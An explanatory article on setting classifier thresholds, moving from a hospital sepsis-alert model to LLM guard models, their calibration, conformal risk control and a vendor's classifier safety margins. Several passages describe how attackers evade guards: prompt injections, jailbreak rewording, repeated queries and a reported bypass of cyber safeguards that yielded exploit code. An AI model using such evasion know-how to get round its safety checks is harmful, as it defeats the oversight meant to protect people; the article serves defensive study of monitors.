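Andrew Wong and others at Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, a base rate of about 7%. At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. Its hit rate was 33% and its false-alarm rate was 17%.

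The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, and the two error rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5. An alert raised the probability of sepsis from 7% to 12%, so staff would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors already knew about many of those cases. Only 183 of the septic patients the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

A different threshold would not have fixed the alerts. If the scores had roughly bell-shaped distributions, catching 80% of the sepsis cases would have meant flagging about 63% of the patients without sepsis.

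Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns partly to predict what doctors have already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients.

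### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 throughout and allowed one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
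| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients flagged | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients had fallen by 35%, largely because hospitals cancelled planned operations, while alerts had risen by 43%. Cancellations alone can't explain the rise, because even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the daily number of alerts would have stayed at 953 and the share of patients with alerts would have risen only to 14%. Two weeks later there were more than 1,500 alerts a day.

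The hospital at Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That is plausible, but the 24-hospital study can't confirm it because it did not measure accuracy. Wong and colleagues point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave died or needed intensive care. Some of the extra alerts may have correctly identified people in danger, though hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. The model had contributed little in ordinary times, so switching it off was probably a small loss.

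### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. They found the threshold that gave a 60% hit rate at each system.

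| Health system | Base rate | Threshold for 60% hits | False-alarm rate | Precision | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had areas under the curve between 0.65 and 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14% on the same patients. But a hospital can't use another hospital's threshold and expect to catch the same share of sepsis cases, even though all four systems had tuned the model locally. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37.

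Base rates do not explain the spread, since MetroHealth has the least sepsis and nearly the highest threshold. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising infections that patients bring with them than those that develop during a complicated stay, which are more common at Michigan and Oregon. This is a spectrum effect, in which error rates change because the cases are easier or harder to recognise. It doesn't mean the scores are miscalibrated. With calibrated scores, hospitals that give the same relative weight to missed cases and false alarms could all use one threshold and accept different hit rates.

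These figures probably make the model look somewhat better than it is. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them, and at Michigan this removed 30% of the cases. It also counted sepsis only in patients whom doctors had tested and treated for infection. An alert can prompt that testing and treatment, so a false alarm may be counted as a correct alert. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which suggests this effect was small. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

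### Three kinds of drift

A fixed threshold can stop working for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

In a base-rate shift, sepsis becomes more or less common, but septic and non-septic patients each look the same as before. At a fixed threshold, the hit rate and false-alarm rate therefore stay the same, while precision changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and much stronger evidence during an epidemic. People with pneumonia cough no more than before, but a larger share of the people who cough have pneumonia. A base-rate shift also leaves the sepsis scores miscalibrated, which a simple formula can correct.

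In an input shift, the mix of patients changes, but a patient with a given record has the same risk as before. This might happen when a city hospital takes over rural clinics. If the model was accurate for every kind of patient, its scores remain calibrated and the cost rule gives the same threshold. The hit rate and false-alarm rate may still change, because the new mix may contain more borderline cases.

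The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, so that the same patient record implies a different risk of sepsis even if the base rate stays the same. This happens when a new virus causes fever, hospitals adopt a more sensitive laboratory test, or the definition of sepsis changes. Someone then has to collect new labels and refit the model.

All three probably happened in April 2020. Severe illness became more common, hospitals no longer had patients awaiting routine surgery, and fever became weaker evidence of a bacterial infection. The absence of surgical patients also complicates any simple explanation based on base rates. They had been the easiest patients to recognise as free of sepsis, so the false-alarm rate among the remaining patients would have risen even if none of them had the virus.

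### Calibration can decay while the ranking holds

Gradual drift is easier to study than the sudden change caused by a pandemic. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predicted which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital. They then tested the models on each of the next nine years. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that the area under the ROC curve stayed at about 0.75 throughout. But kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%, and all the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

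A doctor who treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would have treated more and more people whose real risk was below 10%, and a hospital that monitored only the area under the curve would not have detected this.

Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimation mainly to the falling rate of kidney injury. Overestimation grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest (an average of many decision trees). These differences coincided with changes in how well particular measurements predicted injury. Two models that rank patients equally well can therefore need recalibrating at different times. The researchers recommend updating models when performance starts to change quickly, instead of only once or twice a year.

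EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, had a more severe version of the problem. Van Calster and colleagues report that across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Surgeons were operating on older and sicker people and keeping more of them alive. A base-rate shift alone would have lowered the average prediction, because fewer patients would have had high scores. The area under the curve still showed no steady decline.

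Sometimes the model's ranking of patients does get worse. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes an intensive care sepsis model that was trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and then applied to patients from 2017 to 2019 at a fixed threshold of 10%. Per 100 patients, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the original period. Because both kinds of error increased, changing the threshold could not have restored the earlier performance.

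### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, nobody needs to retrain anything. The likelihood ratio of each score is the same as before, so it is enough to take out the old prior odds (those given by the base rate alone) and put in the new ones:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $p$ is the calibrated score at the old base rate $\pi$, and $p'$ is the corrected score at the new base rate $\pi'$. Suppose a patient scores 0.5 when the base rate is 10%, and the base rate then falls to 1%. The old prior odds were 1 to 9 and the new ones are 1 to 99, so the last factor is 1/11. Multiplying the patient's original odds of 1 by this factor gives odds of 1/11, a probability of 1/12, or about 8%.

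One can also keep the original scores and raise the threshold. If the cost rule requires a 20% risk, the corrected odds must be at least 1 to 4, so the original odds must be at least 11 to 4. This raises the threshold on the original score from 20% to about 73%.

The correction is largest for classifiers trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. If such a classifier is calibrated on its training mix and then screens traffic in which one item in 10,000 is harmful, an item that scores 0.99 has only about a 1% chance of being harmful.

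The formula fails if the original scores were not calibrated, or if the characteristics of either group have changed. For example, sepsis might become more common at a hospital while the patients without it now have fevers too. The correction raises every patient's score because the base rate is higher. It doesn't adjust for fever having become weaker evidence of sepsis, so it may move a feverish patient's score in the wrong direction.

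### Finding the new base rate without labels

The correction requires the new base rate, which is unknown just after a sudden change because nobody has labelled the new cases yet. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker propose estimating it from the classifier's scores on those cases. The method starts with the old base rate, corrects every new score with the formula, and averages the corrected scores to get the next estimate. It repeats this with each new estimate until the estimate stabilizes.

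They tried it on artificial data with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When the true share of one class was 20%, the average estimate was 21.4%. When the true share was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, nearly half too high. Even so, correcting the scores with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true base rate would have given.

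An older method uses only the flag rate, the share of items at or above the threshold. If $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the flag rate is

$$q = \pi h + (1-\pi) f \quad\text{so}\quad \pi = \frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

Lipton and colleagues prove that this approach, extended to any number of classes, converges on the right answer as the samples grow. The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated, as long as $h$ and $f$ differ. But the proof assumes that $h$ and $f$ have not changed, which is true when only the base rate has changed.

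Even when that assumption holds, the base rate is hard to estimate if harm is rare. Suppose a classifier has an 80% hit rate, and a test on 10,000 harmless items puts its false-alarm rate at 1%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The resulting error in the estimated base rate is slightly larger. If the true base rate is 1 in 10,000, that error is more than ten times the base rate itself.

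### Why a count of alerts is not enough

Unless we assume that $h$ and $f$ are unchanged, the formula for the flag rate is one equation with three unknowns. Each row of the following invented example has 10,000 patients.

| | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | 80% | 5% | 575 | 14% |
| More sepsis | 10% | 80% | 5% | 1,250 | 64% |
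| More patients who resemble septic ones | 1% | 80% | 11.8% | 1,250 | 6% |
| Septic patients harder to recognise | 1% | 40% | 5% | 535 | 7% |

The number of alerts more than doubles in both middle rows. The hospital should lower its threshold if sepsis has become more common, because a given score now means a higher risk, but it should probably raise the threshold if more healthy patients resemble septic ones. Someone who saw only the count of 1,250 could not tell which to do. In the last row, the model misses three times as many cases as before, but the number of alerts falls by only 7%, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation.

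The flag rate is still worth watching, since it takes no extra work and a sudden jump shows that something has changed. Lipton and colleagues also suggest checking whether only the base rate has changed. Analysts reweight the old labelled cases to match the estimated new base rate, then compare the inputs from those cases with the new inputs. A clear mismatch means that more than the base rate has changed. A good match is only weakly reassuring, because no analysis of unlabelled data can detect a change in risk if the same records keep arriving in the same proportions.

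### Auditing what the classifier let through

Reviewers can label a random sample of flagged items to estimate precision, and a random sample of unflagged items to estimate the share that is harmful. Together with the flag rate, these two shares determine the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

The flagged sample needs only a few dozen labels to distinguish a precision of 64% from one of 6%. The unflagged sample can also be small if harm is common. In the Michigan validation, about 5.4% of unflagged stays involved sepsis, so reviewing 100 of them would have turned up about five missed cases. Hospitals could have discovered the low hit rate this way in a few days of reading, without waiting for a large study.

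Rare harm makes the same exercise very expensive. Suppose that reviewers check $n$ random unflagged items and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harm among such items is $r$, the chance of this is $(1-r)^n$. Setting it to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. A clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes more than 30,000 labels, all of them harmless. That still isn't evidence of a good classifier if the base rate is itself 1 in 10,000, since one that flagged nothing would leave about the same rate behind. Showing that the classifier misses no more than a tenth of the harm would take about 300,000 clean labels.

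The labels must also be very accurate. If a reviewer wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless items as harmful, a sample of 30,000 will contain about 30 false positives, perhaps ten times the number of true positives. A second person therefore has to recheck every item marked harmful.

Auditors can save work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses should be most common, and weighting the results accordingly. This works well for borderline cases but much less well for a new kind of harm that the classifier scores near zero. Those items are scattered among many more ordinary ones, so a small sample from that range will almost certainly contain none.

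## Guard models cut at a default score of 0.5

Hospitals had to choose the score at which the sepsis model would raise an alert, but chatbot developers often skip that choice because the models that screen messages default to a threshold of 0.5.

A guard model is a language model trained to check a user's message or a chatbot's reply against a list of rules it is given. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced an early and influential example, Meta's *Llama Guard*, by training a small general model on conversations that in-house experts had labelled. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe", a second line lists the rules broken. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) instead answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text breaks one particular rule.

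Later guard models include Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, YuFeng-XGuard and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which covers images. Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", to safe and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe and its loose mode counts them as safe, so developers can choose between two operating points (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

### Reading a score from one word

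Before a language model outputs a word, it assigns a number to every word it could output next. Let $z_u$ be the number for "unsafe" and $z_s$ the number for "safe". The usual score ignores all other words and converts these two numbers into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}$$

The score is above 0.5 exactly when "unsafe" is more probable than "safe". A developer who acts on the verdict is therefore using a threshold of 0.5, perhaps without knowing that there is a score.

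If the score is calibrated, then under the cost rule from the first section, using a threshold of 0.5 means counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. That may be reasonable for mild insults, but few people would accept it for instructions on making explosives.

If the score isn't calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 can imply almost any weighting of misses against false alarms. If only 10% of the messages scoring 0.5 are harmful, the threshold treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If 80% are harmful, it treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss.

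The base-rate correction from the previous section matters here too, because about 48% of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues collected were harmful. Even if Llama Guard were perfectly calibrated on that mix, a message scoring 0.5 would have only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful in traffic where one message in 1,000 is harmful. Flagging it would treat a miss as more than 900 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that somebody might want but that here results from leaving the cutoff at its default.

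### Moving the threshold

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Some were translations of existing English safety tests, edited by native speakers. Others were about local customs, taboos and politics. The paper also varied the threshold for three of the models and measured F1, a common summary of precision and hit rate.

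F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 for both ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, and fell as the threshold rose further. Changing the threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general model not specially trained as a guard, which flagged too much at every threshold.

This is probably because nearly all of Gemma's scores are close to 0 or 1, and moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 only affects items that score between the two. The benchmark also has a "sensitive" category for texts the annotators could not agree on, such as some criticism of Thailand's royal family. Ideally these texts would get middling scores, but all three models often scored them as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

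### The cost ratio inside F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. In terms of counts it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

With calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach, so it is below 0.5 unless the classifier is perfect. The denominator of F1 is the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item, with probability $p$ of being harmful, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1. Although the F1 formula gives false alarms and misses equal weight, under the cost rule this threshold corresponds to counting a miss as $(2-F_1)/F_1$ times as bad as a false alarm, where $F_1$ is the highest F1.

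Another common choice is the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The index is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. That point is the best operating point at a base rate of $\pi$ only if a miss is $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as bad as a false alarm.

The next table applies both measures to the classifier with a d′ of 2 from the first section.

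| Base rate | Highest F1 | Cost ratio implied by F1 | Cost ratio implied by Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.32 | 5 | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 47 | 9,999 |

The two measures nearly agree on a balanced benchmark but differ by a factor of 200 when harm is rare. The F1 ratio also depends on the classifier's quality. Improving the classifier raises its highest F1 and lowers the implied weight given to a miss, even though a missed bomb recipe is as dangerous as before.

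This gives a way to check the Southeast Asian result. If the guards' scores had been calibrated, an F1 peak at a threshold of 0.1 would mean a highest F1 of only 0.2. But most of this benchmark is roughly half harmful, and flagging everything in a half-harmful test set gives an F1 of 0.67, so a calibrated guard would peak at 0.33 or higher. An item scoring 0.1 therefore probably had at least a one in three chance of being harmful, which means the scores near the peak were much too low. This is good evidence that the two guards are miscalibrated on this material, but it isn't a reason to use 0.1 elsewhere, because the best threshold also depends on the share of harmful items in the benchmark and on the relative weight F1 gives to missed harmful items and false alarms.

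Whether Qwen3Guard scores higher in strict or loose mode varies by test, presumably because annotators label borderline content differently. On one test in the Qwen3Guard report, the 4-billion-parameter model has an F1 of 91.6 in strict mode and 73.8 in loose mode. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same model averages 79.6 in strict mode and 86.8 in loose mode.

Researchers still describe such thresholds as optimal without mentioning how much each kind of error matters. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for mathematical guarantees that guard models flag whole regions of harmful text. They call the threshold with the highest Youden's index "the optimal decision boundary for the classifier". For one guard, the guarantees covered 55% of the modelled harmful region at that threshold, and 100% at a lower threshold that caught every harmful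 example in the evaluation set. Which is better depends on how many false alarms the lower threshold causes and how much they matter.

*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product, chooses the threshold that maximises F1 among those with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. It sets this cap because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass the detector above roughly that rate.

### How far off the scores are

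In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. On users' prompts, the guards' average errors ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On chatbots' responses, they ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several of the guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

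A low calibration error on one kind of text did not carry over to others. Under jailbreak attacks (prompts designed to get around safety measures), WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Llama Guard 2's calibration error was 5.8% on answers from the chatbot Qwen and 39.4% on answers from another chatbot, Zephyr. A company that replaces its chatbot may therefore need a new threshold even if it keeps the same guard.

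Some guard models' scores depend largely on the user's question, even when they are meant to rate the chatbot's answer. When Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' answers with a blank space, three versions of Llama Guard gave the blank a 62% to 63% chance of being safe after a harmless question, but only 16% to 29% after a harmful one.

Calibration error also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses, so Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured the two separately on about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks, half of them harmful. Among the general models, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. The appendix to *Safety-Flag* gives the following averages for dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks. The d′ column is calculated from the two error rates and is approximate.

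| Guard | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 16% | 2.1 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 9% | 2.4 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, ShieldGemma misses three times as many harmful items as Aegis, but the two are about equally good at telling harmful items from harmless ones. Most of the difference in misses comes from where the threshold falls among each guard's scores. WildGuard seems better than the rest, though WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlapped with one benchmark.

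Hu attributes many of ShieldGemma's misses to its policy, which covers only four types of harm, and reports that ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark that covers 14 types. Lowering the threshold helps catch these items only if they score higher than harmless text. If a guard scores an uncovered harm no higher than ordinary conversation, a lower threshold raises the false alarm rate as much as the detection rate.

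Even the wording of the prompt can move the operating point. Hu had the general models answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it. Swapping the letters cut Llama 3.1's false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 97% to 33%.

Another option, called abstention, is to send doubtful items to human reviewers. Hu removed the half of the items each general model was least confident about and measured the error rate on the rest. It fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo 2. Reviewing half of a large chatbot's traffic would be infeasible, and this method never sends reviewers the misses the model is confident about.

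### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for overconfident scores is temperature scaling, which divides both $z_u$ and $z_s$ by a constant $T$ before calculating the probability. A $T$ above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the labels on a set of examples most probable.

Hu fitted one temperature for each general model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. At Gemma 2 9B's temperature of 6.2, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.68, and a corrected score of 0.1 corresponds to a raw score of about one in 800,000. A team that set a threshold of 0.1 on the raw scores would therefore be applying a cost ratio far from the 9-to-1 it intended.

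Temperature scaling keeps all items in the same order, so it can't improve the ROC curve. It also leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so Llama 3.1 still flags 85% of harmless items at the default threshold after scaling. A temperature that Hu fitted on data where half the items were harmful still needs correcting for the base rate before use on real traffic.

The benefit also depends on having labelled data like the data the guard will screen. When Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on one small dataset and applied them to the others, the original Llama Guard's average error on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, Llama Guard 3's did not change, and MD-Judge's error on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which adjusts for the guard's score on a blank message and so can move the midpoint. It slightly improved five of six guards on prompts but made WildGuard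 much worse.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that better calibration on average does not guarantee the error rate at a particular threshold. In its example, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, they get 750.

### Choosing a threshold that passes a test

A team that only needs to keep one error rate below a limit can skip calibrated scores and test thresholds directly on labelled data. Statisticians call this risk control, and many of its methods belong to a family called conformal prediction. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) applies a version called Learn Then Test to limit the share of harmful items among those the system lets through.

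1. Choose a limit $\alpha$ for that share, and a probability $\delta$ of wrongly approving a threshold. They use $\delta = 10\%$.
2. List the candidate thresholds, starting with one so low that the system blocks nearly everything. Fix the list and its order before looking at the test labels.
3. At the first threshold, count the labelled items that would get through, $N$, and the harmful ones among them, $K$.
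4. Calculate how probable it would be to see $K$ or fewer harmful items if the true share were exactly $\alpha$:

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

5. If $P$ is at most $\delta$, approve the threshold and test the next, more permissive one. Otherwise stop.
6. Use the most permissive threshold approved. If none passed, block everything.

Suppose the limit is 5% and 100 items get through, two of them harmful. The observed share is 2%, but $P$ is 12%, so the threshold fails. With one harmful item, $P$ is 4% and the threshold passes. Because the team stops at the first failure, it can test many thresholds without increasing the chance of approving a bad one.

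Messoudi and Mansar compared this procedure with two simpler rules. They used several classifiers on six datasets, with limits from 5% to 50%, for 282 combinations. Two datasets were for filtering search results, and the other four concerned safety.

| Rule | Combinations with a measurable result | Share that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold equal to the limit | 250 | 42% |
| Choose the best threshold that met the limit on the labelled sample | 209 | 52% |
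| Learn Then Test | 153 | 8% |

The first rule would be safe if the scores were calibrated. The second picks a threshold at the edge of the limit, so on new data it exceeds the limit about half the time, though usually by little. Learn Then Test often returned no threshold. At a limit of 5%, it returned a threshold in only 10 of 47 cases.

The best illustration is Qwen3Guard on a set of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. The guard ranked items very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, but its calibration error was 47%. A threshold of 0.15 let nearly everything through, and 48% of what passed was harmful. With a threshold chosen by Learn Then Test, 13.5% of what passed was harmful, and 93% of the harmless prompts still got through.

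The 5% limit is meaningful on these datasets because between 44% and 67% of their items are harmful. In traffic with one harmful message in 10,000, a system that blocks nothing would easily meet it. The limit would have to be below the base rate, and the test would then need as many labels as an audit of unflagged items. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 at $\delta = 10\%$, that is about 23,000 labels, all of which must be harmless.

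When harm is rare, it makes more sense to limit the miss rate, as *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) does. Many commercial models also don't reveal word probabilities, so there is no score to apply a threshold to. The paper's method is to write different sets of instructions for the model and test those instead of thresholds. With GPT-5.4 mini on one prompt-injection benchmark, miss-rate limits of 10%, 20% and 30% gave actual miss rates of 1%, 14% and 18% on new data, while 78%, 85% and 89% of harmless inputs got through. The original instructions had missed 38% of harmful inputs.

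Other conformal methods offer a weaker guarantee, that the error rate will be within the limit on average over many possible labelled samples. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) applies one to two image-recognition models. The threshold for missing 5% of fires was 0.28 for one model and 0.42 for the other, so the default of 0.5 was too high for both. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) reports a similar result for models that decide when to offer a user help. The threshold for 2% false alarms varied more than threefold across six models, and the model that ranked cases best had the worst calibration.

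### Where the guarantee stops

All these guarantees assume that future items come from the same source as the labelled ones. If only the base rate of harm changes, a limit on the miss rate still holds. But a limit on the share of harmful items among those let through can fail if harm becomes more common.

New users can change how well a guard separates harmful from harmless prompts, as well as the base rate. *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that guards did this less well in Southeast Asian languages than in English, so a threshold that worked in tests on English messages may not work in Burmese or Tamil.

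Curated prompts may also differ from what people type. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors with thresholds set on 200 prompts from a curated dataset and with thresholds set on prompts from real users. With 200 harmless prompts, a 1% limit on false alarms allows two, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest-scoring prompts.

Attackers are the hardest case because they look for whatever the labelled sample lacked and can try repeatedly. Jawad and colleagues let an attacker submit up to 100 queries per attack and counted a miss if any query got through. The miss rate reached 80% with instructions from two ordinary optimisation methods, but stayed at or below 7% with the instructions that had passed at a limit of 10%.

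That is better than guaranteed, since the guarantee covers only single attempts. The approved instructions missed about 2% of single attacks, and if each of 100 tries had independently succeeded at that rate, 87% of attacks would have got through. Repeated attempts at the same attack evidently tend to fail together. An attacker who changes strategy after each refusal could do much better, and Jawad and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover such an attacker. The instructions that achieved the low miss rate also blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

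## Claude Fable 5 and its deliberate safety margin

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described in some detail how it sets a classifier's threshold when people try to get past the classifier. Its method dates from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for which its researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content, and had a language model turn the rules into thousands of training examples. Classifiers trained on these examples blocked help with weapons of mass destruction. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses two-stage screening, in which a first test that needs little computing runs before a classifier that needs more. It needed about a fortieth of the computing of a classifier that read every exchange in full, and it refused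 only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Both systems screened for a narrow range of requests, but in June 2026 Anthropic began to screen for a much wider range.

### Four versions in three months

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners, mainly people who defend important computer systems. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for large-scale attempts to copy the model's abilities, and sent them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said that these diversions, which it calls fallbacks, happened in under 5% of sessions, and that it was diverting most biology and chemistry requests for the time being.

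According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the cyber screening has two stages. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Whether traffic is blocked depends on both results. The first stage has to be very sensitive because the second checks only what the first flags.

Three days after the launch, the US government put both models under export controls that barred access by foreign nationals. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the cyber safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone.

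The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new one diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. Most questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

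Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, and Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifies that this figure is for sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Axios also mentions 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, but this is probably the August improvement, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and a threshold that suited Fable 5.1 may not suit a more capable model.

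### What the margin is for

Anthropic explains its thresholds with diagrams that arrange requests from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right. Dual-use requests, which could serve either purpose, are in between. Anthropic blocks or diverts every request to the right of a boundary, which it places among probably harmless requests, to the left of where dual use begins. The safety margin is the range between the boundary and the start of dual use. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much wider than for any earlier model, and in biology it covered nearly the whole subject.

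Much of what Anthropic calls a margin may simply result from a high cost ratio. When that ratio is high, the cost rule from the first section flags many requests that are probably harmless.

Attackers are a second reason for a margin. The cost rule assumes that harmful items score as they did in testing, which may no longer hold when somebody rewords a request to look innocent. Suppose a classifier has a d′ of 4, with harmless scores centred on 0 and harmful ones on 4. A threshold of 2 catches 98% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones. If attackers find wording that lowers their scores by 1, the hit rate drops to 84%. Lowering the threshold to 1 restores the hit rate to 98% but raises the false-alarm rate to 16%. Such a margin protects against disguises up to a certain strength, but harmless users face the extra false alarms every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

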